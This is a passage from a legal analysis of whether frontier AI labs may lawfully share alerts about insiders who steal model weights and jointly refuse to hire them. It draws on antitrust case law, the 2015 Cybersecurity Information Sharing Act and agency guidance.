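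Several of these experts have confidence in the rule of reason. Most plaintiffs who sue under it fail at the first step, proving substantial harm to competition. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, reviewed decisions from 1999 to 2009 and found that courts disposed of 97 percent of rule-of-reason cases at this step. A lab's odds would be worse, because three leading labs together would have more market power than many defendants, and a court might judge a hold-back under the per se rule instead. Still, the figure helps explain why an antitrust lawyer might think a modest alert system needs no new statute.

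The agencies could publish general guidelines or respond to specific plans, as the Justice Department does with business review letters and the FTC does with advisory opinions. One panellist stressed that these responses should be "prompt". Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under current law. Labs would then coordinate through a body with published procedures instead of a private contract like the example pact.

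In a comment to the agencies for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott recommends that they go further than describing the law and issue guidance that presumes limited AI research ventures to be procompetitive. Agency staff would then treat such a venture as lawful unless they had a reason to object. This could help the labs' shared testing facility but would do little for the five-year hiring ban, which is not research.

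Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins also thinks the argument over a waiver has made the law look stricter than it is. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller says frontier labs can already work together on safety through several routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Labs would therefore have to choose a route based on the risk. A conversation about a software flaw may need only a lawyer's advice, whereas a joint facility with rules about who may use it could justify waiting months for a business review letter.

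Members of the panel also gave reasons against legislation. One expert said that, judging by history, a one-size-fits-all statute was unlikely to be coherent or good for competition. Another feared that new technology would soon make legislators' rules obsolete, and noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. A third warned that industries have a long record of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and thought a general exemption would make this easier.

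In 2007, the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had created to review antitrust law, recommended immunity only for conduct that would otherwise expose firms to liability and that is necessary for a specific social goal more important than free competition. Supporters of a safe harbor for information sharing have trouble with the first condition, since they accept that much of this sharing is already legal. Supporters of a safe harbor for slowdowns can easily meet that condition, but they must also show that a slowdown is necessary and that an agreement among the labs, without a legal mandate, is the right way to get one.

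The Chamber's results need careful reading because its contributors answered anonymously, so readers cannot tell whether any of them works for a lab or for plaintiffs. The question was also about slowing or coordinating releases, the labs' most legally risky proposal. An expert who opposes an exemption for that might accept a narrow one for security alerts. The answers are even weaker evidence of experts' views on a list of people whom no lab will hire.

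Agencies can easily amend guidance, but they can also abandon it, as both agencies did with their collaboration guidelines in December 2024. A lab could build an expensive security programme around new guidelines, only for them to be withdrawn after an election. One of the panellists who preferred guidance admitted wishing for "more confidence" in today's antitrust agencies.

Stan reports that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which suggests that the company judged at least some cooperation to be lawful or worth the risk. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the consumers from suing, although a judge might have found the department's reasoning persuasive. Guidance could therefore reassure labs that mainly fear losing in court, but it would do much less for a lab that fears the cost of being sued at all.

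### Where the views part

Few of the critics object to labs sharing safety information as such. Teachout says that labs can do it without collusion, and Felstead accepts that much of it might survive a lawsuit. They would have more trouble agreeing on what labs may share. Competitors could learn about a lab's plans from a warning that a breach has delayed its next model, while a warning about a flaw in widely used software would reveal nothing about its prices or plans. An alert that names an engineer could affect that person's chances of getting another job. Assefi's remark in April suggests that the Justice Department sees information sharing itself as a possible violation. A blanket statement that sharing safety information is legal would therefore leave the difficult cases unresolved.

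They also differ on who may be shut out. Ferguson's argument is a reason to distrust any standard that established labs can use against a newcomer, even if they adopt it in good faith. Felstead counts standard-setting among the useful forms of cooperation, and one of the Chamber's experts thinks it can work under current law. For clause 3 of the example pact, much would depend on whether a lab that failed the standard had a fair chance to correct the fault and return. The public debate has been mostly about excluding firms and far less about excluding individual workers, although the engineer on the list could go five years without a job at any of the three labs.

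People who prefer guidance disagree about whether safety should count as a defence. One of the Chamber's experts voted for guidance over an exemption but objected to weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In this expert's view, the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) arguably rules it out, the agencies lack the expertise for it, and accepting safety as a reason would invite other social and economic goals. If the objection is correct, guidance cannot protect a hold-back that plainly reduces competition, because only Congress, not an agency, could create a defence that the courts reject. That would give people who want labs to be able to pause together a stronger reason to ask for a statute, but not people who only want labs to exchange alerts.

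Whether labs are really afraid of antitrust law is a factual question on which commentators disagree. A Lawfare piece argued that the "mere perception" of possible enforcement can deter risk-averse companies from cooperating. A panellist who saw no need for an exemption still conceded that going without one risks discouraging useful conduct. Sacks thinks the companies are only pretending to be afraid, and OpenAI did go ahead despite the risk. But a chief executive's willingness to take a risk is weak evidence of what the company's lawyers will let a security engineer tell a rival. Examples of useful warnings that lawyers blocked would be better evidence, but companies have little reason to publish them.

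The last disagreement is about whether Congress could keep an exemption narrow. Felstead would require slowdowns to be transparent, temporary and open to review. Sceptics can reply that the industry has not asked for anything so limited. Amodei wanted rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development, as Godoy reports, and by October AI companies were seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The one quoted expert who was open to an exemption feared a slippery slope if labs had neither an exemption nor guidance, and wanted one or the other for "any explicit coordination". On that view, labs that cooperate informally may gradually do more together if no statute or guideline sets limits.

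## Whether labs may share intelligence about insider threats

Supporters and critics of a safe harbor mostly agree that labs may share some safety information. Clause 1 of the example pact raises the question of how much, because the labs' alerts under it sometimes name the person involved. Competitors in many industries already tell one another how an attacker got past a security control. Sharing a name is more sensitive because the labs also compete to hire the same engineers.

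### How courts judge information exchange

An exchange of information can help prove a hidden agreement on prices, which is illegal per se. If a plaintiff challenges only the exchange itself, courts apply the rule of reason.

In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), makers of hardwood flooring gave their trade association details of their costs, stocks and completed sales. The association sent back averages and summaries that did not identify customers, and the trade press published many of the figures. Members met to discuss the market, but the government did not prove that they had agreed on prices or output. The Supreme Court found no violation. It accepted that well-informed sellers may end up charging similar prices, and thought firms should be free to learn the facts of their own trade.

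In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court found that makers of cardboard boxes had violated antitrust law by exchanging price information, even though none had promised to charge a given price. The eighteen producers made about 90 percent of the shipments from plants in the south-eastern United States. When one asked what a competitor was charging a particular customer, the competitor usually answered, expecting the same favor later. One maker's boxes were much like another's, so buyers chose on price, and a seller who knew a rival's latest quote had little reason to go far below it.

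The wallboard makers in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) had a better excuse for phoning one another to check prices. A federal law against price discrimination let them cut the price for one customer to match a competitor's offer, and customers sometimes lied about such offers. The Court rejected this defence because the law required only a good-faith belief that the competing offer was real, and a seller could usually form that belief without calling the competitor. But the Court also said that exchanging information is not always harmful and can make a market more competitive, and it told courts to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

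*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied the same approach to pay. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that she said employed 80 to 90 percent of the industry's managerial, professional and technical staff. The companies surveyed one another's salaries in detail and met to discuss the results. Todd said this held pay down, even without an agreement on what to pay. The trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, revived it. Judge Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the data were current and included plans for future salaries. Some figures covered as few as three companies, and employees could not see any of the data.

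A court judging clause 1 would therefore ask what the labs share, how current and specific it is, how concentrated the market is, and whether the information helps them align prices or pay. Concentration counts against the labs, since there are only three of them, fewer than the defendants in any of these cases. For years the Justice Department and the FTC also offered a rule of thumb for surveys of health care prices and wages, and firms in other industries borrowed it. A survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five firms, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, and three labs could not have met the five-firm condition anyway.

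The antitrust risk depends on how the labs write the alerts. A careless alert might reveal commercial information, such as what a lab charges or pays, that isn't needed to describe a break-in. Suppose Lab A reports that an engineer copied the weights of its next model, that it will retrain part of the model, and that the June release will slip to September. Labs B and C now know they have three extra months. They could use the time to test their own models more carefully, or to delay a price cut they had planned for June. Lab A could have shared the useful part of the warning without mentioning the release.

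### Warnings about dishonest customers

The labs' best precedent is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Maple Flooring*. Cement makers let builders reserve cement for a particular construction job at a fixed price. Builders did not have to take the cement, so they could buy elsewhere if the market price fell, but they could insist on delivery at the old price if it rose.

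Some builders abused this by reserving the full amount from several makers. Suppose a bridge needs 1,000 barrels, and the builder reserves 1,000 from each of three makers at $2 a barrel. If the price rises to $3, the builder takes all 3,000, puts 1,000 into the bridge, and saves $2,000 by using the rest on other jobs. Because the contracts did not entitle builders to that extra cement, the makers' association collected reports of these contracts and sent inspectors to check how much cement each job needed. It also circulated the names of customers who were late in paying.

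The government argued that the cement makers' information exchange helped keep prices uniform. The Court upheld the exchange because sellers may share facts that protect them from fraud, and each maker remained free to decide what to do about a suspicious customer. In *Container*, the Court treated the cement makers' need for this protection as the crucial difference between the two cases.

Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to credit information. In *Michelman v. Clark-Schwebel Fiber Glass Corp.* (1976), suppliers of fibreglass fabric had discussed whether a customer was likely to pay its bills. The Second Circuit held that competitors may exchange such information as long as each makes its own decision about the customer. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), however, the Supreme Court held it illegal per se for beer wholesalers to agree that none of them would give retailers interest-free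 credit.

*Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011) involved closer contact. Factors are finance companies that buy unpaid invoices from clothing makers and take on the risk that a shop will not pay, so they strongly influence which shops can buy on credit. Several of them regularly discussed the finances of Factory 2-U, a discount clothing chain. After the chain went bankrupt, its bankruptcy trustee claimed that the factors had conspired to cut off its credit. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that sharing credit information is lawful by itself, and noted that the factors had made different decisions about the chain at different times, which made an agreement hard to infer.

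The comparison with clause 1 is close in one respect. Lab A is warning possible victims about someone who has already harmed it, much as a cement maker warned others about a builder. If Lab B receives the name, makes its own inquiries and hires the engineer for a job without access to weights, while Lab C turns the engineer down, their conduct looks like the factors' conduct.

But an unpaid invoice is easier to verify than a suspicion. Lab A may have misread a log file, or an engineer may have copied a folder by accident. A lab could also abuse the system by reporting a talented employee who has just resigned to join a competitor. If staff feared this, some would stay where they were, and the labs could pay them less. The credit cases did not involve this harm to competition for workers. The labs could reduce this harm by requiring someone outside the engineer's team to investigate before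 an alert is sent, and by requiring prompt corrections.

An engineer who sued over the alerts alone would still have a difficult case. Under the rule of reason, the engineer would have to show harm to competition in a labour market, not just a lost job offer, and alerts about a few names a year among thousands of researchers probably would not cause such harm. Clause 2 changes this, because the labs have agreed in advance not to hire a listed defector. In the example pact, the alerts supply the names for that list, so the labs could not claim that each acts on them independently. To keep the protection of *Michelman*, they would have to drop the hiring ban and avoid telling each other how they responded to a name.

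European law is similar in principle but may be stricter for three leading labs. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered a register in which Spanish lenders shared borrowers' credit histories. It held that such a register does not generally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lender supplied the information, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. The market for frontier models is probably too concentrated to meet the first condition. Alerts sent directly from Lab A to Labs B and C would reveal their source, and a fourth lab would not receive them.

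Closed groups have drawn similar criticism in the United States. In April 2026 Anthropic let more than 40 companies that maintain important software use its Claude Mythos model early, so that they could find and fix flaws. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that this consortium, Project Glasswing, might violate section 1 because its members could secure their products before competitors could. Security alerts that only three labs receive would give those labs a smaller advantage of the same kind. Admitting any lab that can keep the alerts confidential would answer most of that objection.

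### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

The 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, issued by the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, explains how antitrust law applies when companies share information about cyberattacks. The agencies said they would use the rule of reason and consider the purpose of an exchange, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition. Companies that share threat information are nearly always trying to protect their networks. The information is usually technical, such as a threat signature, which is a string of data that identifies a piece of malicious software. The agencies concluded that sharing it was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition".

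They relied partly on a business review letter from 2000. The Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the energy industry, wanted to help companies exchange security practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps later about attacks in progress. The Justice Department did not object, because the institute would limit the exchange to physical and digital security and forbid any discussion of prices, purchasing or future product innovation. AI labs would find that last condition harder to meet than power companies, because a full account of the theft of an unreleased model would also describe a future product.

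None of the agencies' main examples involves a disloyal employee, but the statement cites a 1998 letter about companies sharing fixes for the Year 2000 computer bug. In it, the department warned that it would be concerned if the companies used the programme to agree not to deal with certain suppliers. A court could easily apply that warning to an agreement not to hire an engineer, even though an engineer is not a supplier in the usual sense.

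The statement also relies heavily on the collaboration guidelines that the agencies have since withdrawn. The court decisions behind those guidelines remain good law, so a lab can still use the statement's reasoning, but with less assurance that today's officials agree with it.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" with each other for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption also covers helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. A separate provision requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing indicators or defensive measures if the sharing complied with the Act. Early dismissal may be worth more to a lab than a good defence at trial, because it avoids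 most of the cost of discovery.

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several listed items. These include a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, and the harm an incident has caused, including what the attacker took. The list also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it. A cybersecurity threat is an action "on or through an information system" that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the system or the information on it. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat, such as a firewall rule.

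Stealing weights over a lab's network easily meets this definition of a threat. The Act would not cover an engineer who memorises a training method and describes it to a rival in person, because that disclosure does not happen on or through an information system. This gap matters because a few sentences about how to train a model can be worth a great deal to a competitor.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must also remove any personal information that it knows is about a specific person and is not directly related to the threat. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains how to apply this rule. When sharing a fraudulent email, a company can usually include the sender's address, because it helps others recognise the attack, but usually has to remove the recipients' names. A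 company that knowingly leaves in irrelevant personal information loses the Act's protection for that disclosure.

Losing the protection does not make the disclosure illegal, as the two departments expressly say. Companies that were lawfully sharing information before 2015 did not have to change their practices. A lab whose alert falls outside the Act would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust case law, including *Cement* and *Michelman*.

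### Whether a named employee fits the definition

Suppose Lab A wants to tell Labs B and C that an engineer copied weights to a personal drive and has since left. The strongest argument for including the name comes from another example in the 2024 guidance. If attackers take over an employee's email account at a large company and use it to send fraudulent messages, outsiders cannot filter them out without knowing the exact address. The company may share the address, even though it identifies a person, because it is directly related to the threat. Lab A could argue that the engineer's name is also directly related to the threat, because Labs B and C cannot recognise the thief among their job applicants from a description of how the copying was done.

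Other parts of the guidance suggest limits on sharing information about insiders. The departments list human resources information, including hiring decisions and disciplinary actions, among the types of private information unlikely to be directly related to a cybersecurity threat. They also advise companies to describe the targets of an attack by job title where that is enough. They quote a Senate report that said the definition was meant for attackers' techniques and malicious software, not for "sensitive personal and business information". The only insiders mentioned in the list of indicators are those whom an attacker tricks into helping "unwittingly".

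What a lab may share depends largely on how far its investigation has gone. If Lab A has proof that a former engineer is still using stolen passwords, the engineer's account names, device identifiers and private email address look like ordinary threat indicators. The engineer's name may also qualify if the other labs need it to stop the attack. Sharing the name of an engineer who made an unexplained download is much harder to justify, because Lab A does not yet know whether there was a threat. The engineer's performance reviews would almost certainly fall outside the Act in either case.

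Lab A might also be able to share what it knows as "assistance" with an investigation. The antitrust exemption covers assistance as well as indicators, and the duty to remove personal information applies to indicators. If Lab B discovers a theft and asks whether a particular former employee of Lab A did something similar, a truthful answer could count as assistance. But the provision that requires courts to dismiss lawsuits covers only indicators and defensive measures, so Lab A might have an antitrust defence and still face other claims from the former employee.

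Neither route protects what the labs do after sharing the information. The Act does not permit boycotts, price fixing or exchanges about future competitive plans, even among companies that share security information. Labs B and C could not use it to defend an agreement not to hire the engineer.

Commentators disagree about how well the Act suits AI. Just Security argued that it covers traditional cybersecurity but not the newer risks from AI models. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an organisation through which companies share threat intelligence, thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wanted Congress to add terms such as distillation. The dispute matters less for insider theft than for dangerous model capabilities, because copying a secret file is a traditional cybersecurity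 problem even if the file contains a frontier model.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act is in force on 5 December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It originally ran until 30 September 2025, then lapsed for six weeks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) reports that on 12 November 2025 Congress extended it to 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that this extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date. A stopgap measure set the current deadline, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend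 the protections through 2035.

A long extension has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over online speech, Roll Call reports. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, which may end the deadlock, but a lab designing an alert system today cannot be sure the exemption will exist next month. Congress made the February extension retroactive, which helped companies that had kept sharing during the lapse, though they could not have counted on that when they sent their alerts.

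Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, though he thought the uncertainty might have kept some from starting. Lawyers for three labs that have never exchanged the names of suspected insiders may likewise advise waiting for a longer extension.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capability advances specific to frontier AI. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. An employee's theft of model weights could count as a threat under those terms, but outsiders cannot tell whether members report such incidents to each other. There is also no public evidence that they exchange the names of employees involved.

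The Forum's disclosures about distillation suggest that its members are cautious. Chris Meserole, its executive director, testified that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of the same concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it, according to testimony quoted by Just Security. Countering it would require mostly technical information, such as where suspicious accounts connect from and how they behave. Companies that hesitate to discuss how to stop copying by foreign competitors are unlikely to be freely exchanging accusations against their own staff.

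SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, and neither are any start-ups. If an engineer left a member lab with stolen weights and applied to one of those companies, it would not receive a warning through the Forum.

### What an alert may safely contain

The safest way to run clause 1 is to separate the kinds of information that a single alert might mix. The table applies if the three labs exchange the alerts directly and the 2015 Act remains in force.

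| Content | Example | Antitrust risk | Protection under the 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack technique | The thief split the weights into small files that the upload monitor missed | Very low | Yes |
| Anonymised incident | An employee with access to training systems copied part of a model to a personal drive | Low, if the alert leaves out release dates and product plans | Yes for the technical facts, doubtful for the rest |
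| Named person | The same alert with the engineer's name | Moderate if each lab decides alone what to do, high if they have agreed not to hire the person | Doubtful, and weakest for a mere suspect |
| Pay or hiring plans | Lab A will raise retention bonuses for the affected team by 20 percent | High | No |

An anonymised alert can still identify someone. If only six people at Lab A had access to a set of model weights and one of them changed jobs last month, a recruiter at Lab B may work out the name in minutes. Lab A could reduce the risk by waiting a few weeks and describing a larger group of staff, but it cannot wait if an attack is in progress.

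Pay is the easiest item to leave out, although security staff may see a reason to discuss it. A lab that loses secrets through departing researchers might want to know what its competitors pay so that it can raise pay to keep its remaining researchers. *Todd* shows why it should not ask them. Exchanging current pay figures would help three competing employers avoid paying more than necessary, but would not help them learn how a thief gained access.

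A lab that names someone also has to consider defamation law and the privacy laws of the places where its staff live. If an outside body collects the reports and supplies them to employers, the Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply, giving people the right to see and dispute reports about them.

### What would settle the matter

A lawsuit over alerts alone would give the clearest answer, though no lab will want to be the defendant. Suppose an engineer sued three labs that had shared the engineer's name but had no agreement about hiring. If a federal appeals court applied *Michelman* and dismissed the case, labs in that circuit would know that employers may share facts about misconduct, just as suppliers may share facts about bad debts.

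A business review letter would be quicker. The labs could send the Justice Department a written procedure that sets out who may issue an alert and what evidence they need, and that forbids recipients to discuss their response. The 2000 letter is a useful model, but it dealt with technical information, so the department would have to give new guidance on naming workers. Singh notes that the department expedited several such letters during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together.

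The agencies could also answer the question in general guidance. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on new guidelines for collaborations among competitors. As of August they had not issued guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. A planned information-sharing centre for AI, which the Department of Homeland Security would supervise, could remove names and product details before passing on a report. It could also warn companies that do not belong to the Forum.

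Whether labs may share names needs a more specific answer. The Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department could give one by adding an example to their guidance on the 2015 Act, which they last updated in April 2024. The example could state whether a company may name a former employee whom it has found, after an investigation, to have stolen files. But the guidance does not have the force of law, so a court could disagree. Congress could remove that doubt by including the same rule when it next renews the Act.

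## Whether labs may jointly refuse to hire people who broke security rules

Clause 2 of the example pact bars Labs A, B and C from hiring anyone on their shared list of defectors for five years. The cases on warning competitors about dishonest customers don't protect this ban, because it doesn't let each lab decide for itself whom to hire. Courts apply separate rules to group boycotts and no-poach agreements, and the labs would have to defend the ban under both.

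### How the boycott rule grew strict and then narrowed

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the defendants had a motive much like the labs'. They were 176 dress manufacturers, with allies in the textile trade, who believed that competitors were stealing their designs and selling cheap copies. Neither patent nor copyright protected the designs, so the Guild set up its own enforcement system. It sent "shoppers" into stores to look for copies, and its tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy and heard appeals. The Guild listed uncooperative shops on red cards and fined members who sold to them. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies.

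The Guild said its methods were reasonable and necessary to protect manufacturers, workers, shops and customers. The Federal Trade Commission declined to hear much of its evidence for this, and the Court approved this refusal. The Court held that a boycott meant to destroy a competing trade was illegal even if there was a good reason for it. It also objected that the Guild had become "an extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and punishments.

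The Court said its answer would be the same even if every state treated copying as a civil wrong. That weakens any argument by the labs that stealing trade secrets is illegal, while copying a dress was not clearly so. The labs have a better argument about purpose. The Guild wanted to eliminate cheaper dresses, which customers were happy to buy, whereas labs that exclude a thief are not trying to eliminate a cheaper product. They would lose that argument if they began blacklisting engineers who left to found competitors.

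The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule most strictly in *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959). Klor's, a small appliance shop in San Francisco, claimed that the department store chain next door had persuaded ten national manufacturers and their distributors to refuse it goods or charge it more. The defendants did not dispute this at that stage, but showed that hundreds of other shops in the area sold appliances and argued that customers had therefore lost nothing. The Court rejected this defence, holding that a group boycott is not lawful "merely because the victim is just one merchant" whose loss makes little difference to the economy. An engineer whom labs jointly refused to hire could use the same reasoning if the labs pointed to the thousands of researchers they do employ.

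The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest ran a purchasing cooperative, which expelled one of them without giving it a reason or a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy at the cooperative's prices, but it lost its share of the profits, about $10,000 in its last year. The Court declined to condemn the expulsion per se. The boycotts it had condemned per se usually cut a competitor off from something it needed, often came from dominant firms, and generally had no plausible efficiency reason. Courts should apply the rule of reason unless such a cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something that competitors need. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Court also confined the per se rule on boycotts to agreements among direct competitors, but this limit does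 not help the labs, which compete directly.

Ryan Baasch said there are at least five frontier labs in the United States. If he is right, an engineer on a list shared by three of them could still apply to at least two others, and to universities, start-ups and ordinary software companies. The engineer's lawyer would answer that very few employers own enough computing power to train a frontier model. Someone who specialises in that work and is barred from three of those employers has lost much of the market for their skill.

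The labs would also need an efficiency justification. They could argue that fear of theft makes them limit each researcher to their own part of a project. If a shared no-hire list deterred theft, each lab could let its staff see more and build better models sooner. This is plausible, but the labs would need evidence for it, and a judge would ask why each lab's own vetting could not do the same.

### Cases about excluding people

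Employers who jointly control hiring have sometimes said they only want to keep order. In *Anderson v. Shipowners Association of the Pacific Coast* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a complaint against associations whose members ran nearly all American merchant ships on the Pacific Coast. Every seaman had to register, take a number, wait his turn and carry a certificate that served as his personal record and the basis of his future employment. The associations also fixed his wages. Anderson, a seaman for more than 20 years, could not register because he failed to produce a discharge book. A ship's mate told him to report for duty anyway, but when he came aboard, the mate had orders to take men only through the associations' office.

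The Court held that these facts, if true, violated the Sherman Act because each shipowner had surrendered its freedom to choose its own crew. This was so even if the owners meant only to regulate employment. The labs surrender much less, since they still set their own pay and choose freely among everyone who is not on the list. But they give up all freedom to hire anyone who is on it. If Lab B investigated, concluded that Lab A had misread a log file, and wanted to hire the listed engineer, the agreement would stop it, just as the shipowners' agreement stopped the mate from hiring the sailor he wanted.

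Sports leagues have had more success. Jack Molinas, a professional basketball player, admitted in 1954 that he had bet on his own team to win and received about $400. His contract and the league's constitution prohibited gambling. The league's president suspended him indefinitely and said he would never let him return. Molinas sued for $3 million. In *Molinas v. NBA* (1961), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the case. The judge thought the league needed the rule to survive, because gambling scandals had shattered public confidence in basketball. Betting only on his own team was no excuse, since each decision not to bet showed bookmakers what an insider thought of the team's chances.

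Professional golfer Jane Blalock won a similar case. In May 1972, four observers appointed by the Ladies Professional Golf Association said she had illegally moved her ball. The association's executive board disqualified her from the tournament, fined her $500 and put her on probation. Two days after telling her, the board voted to suspend her for a year instead, without hearing from her first. All five board members played against her for prize money, and the association's rules barred members from competing for prizes elsewhere without permission. In *Blalock v. Ladies Professional Golf Association* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia held the suspension illegal per se. The judge stressed that her competitors had used "completely unfettered, subjective discretion" and stood to gain financially from her absence.

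| Case | Who decided | What the rule protected | Length | Notice and hearing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anderson* | Associations of employers | Employers' control of hiring | As long as the registry lasted | Not discussed | Illegal on the facts claimed |
| *Molinas* | The league's president | Public trust in the games | Indefinite | Published rule and a written admission, but he complained of no hearing | Lawful |
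| *Blalock* | Five competing players | Honest scoring | One year | The board voted before hearing her | Illegal per se |
| Clause 2 | The three labs | Model weights and secrets | Five years | None specified | Untested |

Who imposed the ban mattered more in these cases than how long it lasted. A permanent exclusion survived, while a one-year suspension did not. The *Blalock* judge distinguished *Molinas* because Molinas's competitors had not imposed his ban. The judge also distinguished *Deesen v. Professional Golfers' Association* (1966), in which a committee made up almost entirely of people who did not compete with the golfer had applied fixed standards of play. Under clause 2, Lab A makes the accusation and benefits most if it succeeds, because the ban keeps a skilled former employee away from its competitors.

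The labs also have a weaker claim than the league to be protecting a joint product. If one basketball team employs a gambler, fans may doubt its games against every other team. If Lab B hires a thief, it puts its own weights at risk, but Lab C's customers have no reason to trust Lab C's models less. The comparison works better for the testing facility the three labs share, where a thief admitted by one lab could steal from the other two.

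The value of notice and appeal is less certain. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the Court said that a fair procedure cannot save an agreement that is illegal per se, and that the lack of one cannot make a lawful agreement illegal. That weakens part of the reasoning in *Blalock*, although the exclusion in that case might still be illegal per se because the golf association controlled professional tournaments. Under the rule of reason, a good procedure would still help the labs as evidence of their purpose. If they investigate carefully and let an outsider overturn their findings, it is easier to believe that they are trying to catch thieves rather than discourage resignations.

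### Agreements not to recruit

In *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010), the Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over five agreements not to "cold call" employees, which means approaching people who had not applied for a job. When Apple complained about Google's recruiters in 2006 and 2007, Google investigated and reported back both times. Employees could still apply on their own, but the department considered the agreements illegal per se. They had no time limit, covered every kind of job, and were not tied to any joint project.

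The companies settled, and the court entered its final judgment in March 2011, according to the Department of Justice. The judgment barred similar agreements for five years but awarded the engineers no money, so they brought a class action. In September 2015, Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel in *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*. The settlement was worth $415 million, or about $5,800 for each of more than 64,000 workers, according to Fox Business' *Judge approves $415 million settlement in suit alleging Apple, Google colluded*. Koh had rejected an earlier settlement of $324.5 million as too low.

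Clause 2 is stricter than these agreements in one way, because it forbids hiring as well as cold calls. But it applies to far fewer people, and their old employer has presumably dismissed them and doesn't want them back. Lab A is not trying to keep a valued engineer at a low salary by stopping other labs from making offers.

The list could still hold down pay for people who never appear on it. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year at Lab A, and Lab B offers $1.3 million. The engineer once copied some work files to a home computer to finish a project over a weekend, and a manager mentions that the security team might have to look into it. If an investigation could end in a five-year ban at three labs, the engineer may turn down the offer, and Lab A would avoid paying an extra $300,000 a year to match it.

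The labs would try to defend the ban as an ancillary restraint. In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare Services* (2021), the Ninth Circuit considered two agencies that supplied travelling nurses to hospitals and sometimes worked together, one of which had promised not to recruit the other's staff. The court applied the rule of reason because the promise made the joint work possible, since neither agency would share assignments with a partner that might take its nurses. The labs can make that argument only for employees involved in a joint project. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), another federal appeals court revived a challenge to a ban on hiring between McDonald's restaurants. It doubted that benefits to customers could justify holding down workers' pay. If other courts agree, the labs could not defend clause 2 just by showing that it makes the public safer, because the engineers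 would be the ones harmed.

Executives could also face prosecution. In 2016 the Justice Department announced that it would treat naked no-poach and wage-fixing agreements as crimes, but it has had little success with juries. JD Supra's *A Labor of Love* lists seven criminal cases brought since December 2020. Four ended without a conviction on the antitrust charges, the department dropped a fifth, and one company pleaded guilty. In the seventh, a jury convicted a home health care executive in April 2025. This was the first such verdict, but it was for fixing nurses' wages rather than refusing to hire.

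The best-known acquittal was of DaVita, a dialysis company, and its former chief executive. The judge refused to dismiss the charges, holding that employers had fair warning that no-poach agreements are illegal per se, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of Justice Prosecutions in Employment-Related Antitrust Suits Fall Flat*. But the judge also told the jury to convict only if the defendants had intended to end meaningful competition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lessons From the First Criminal No-Poach Trial*. Prosecutors would find that hard to prove against labs that still compete to hire everyone except a few people accused of theft. A civil plaintiff needs much less proof, so a lawsuit by the engineer is a more likely threat than prosecution.

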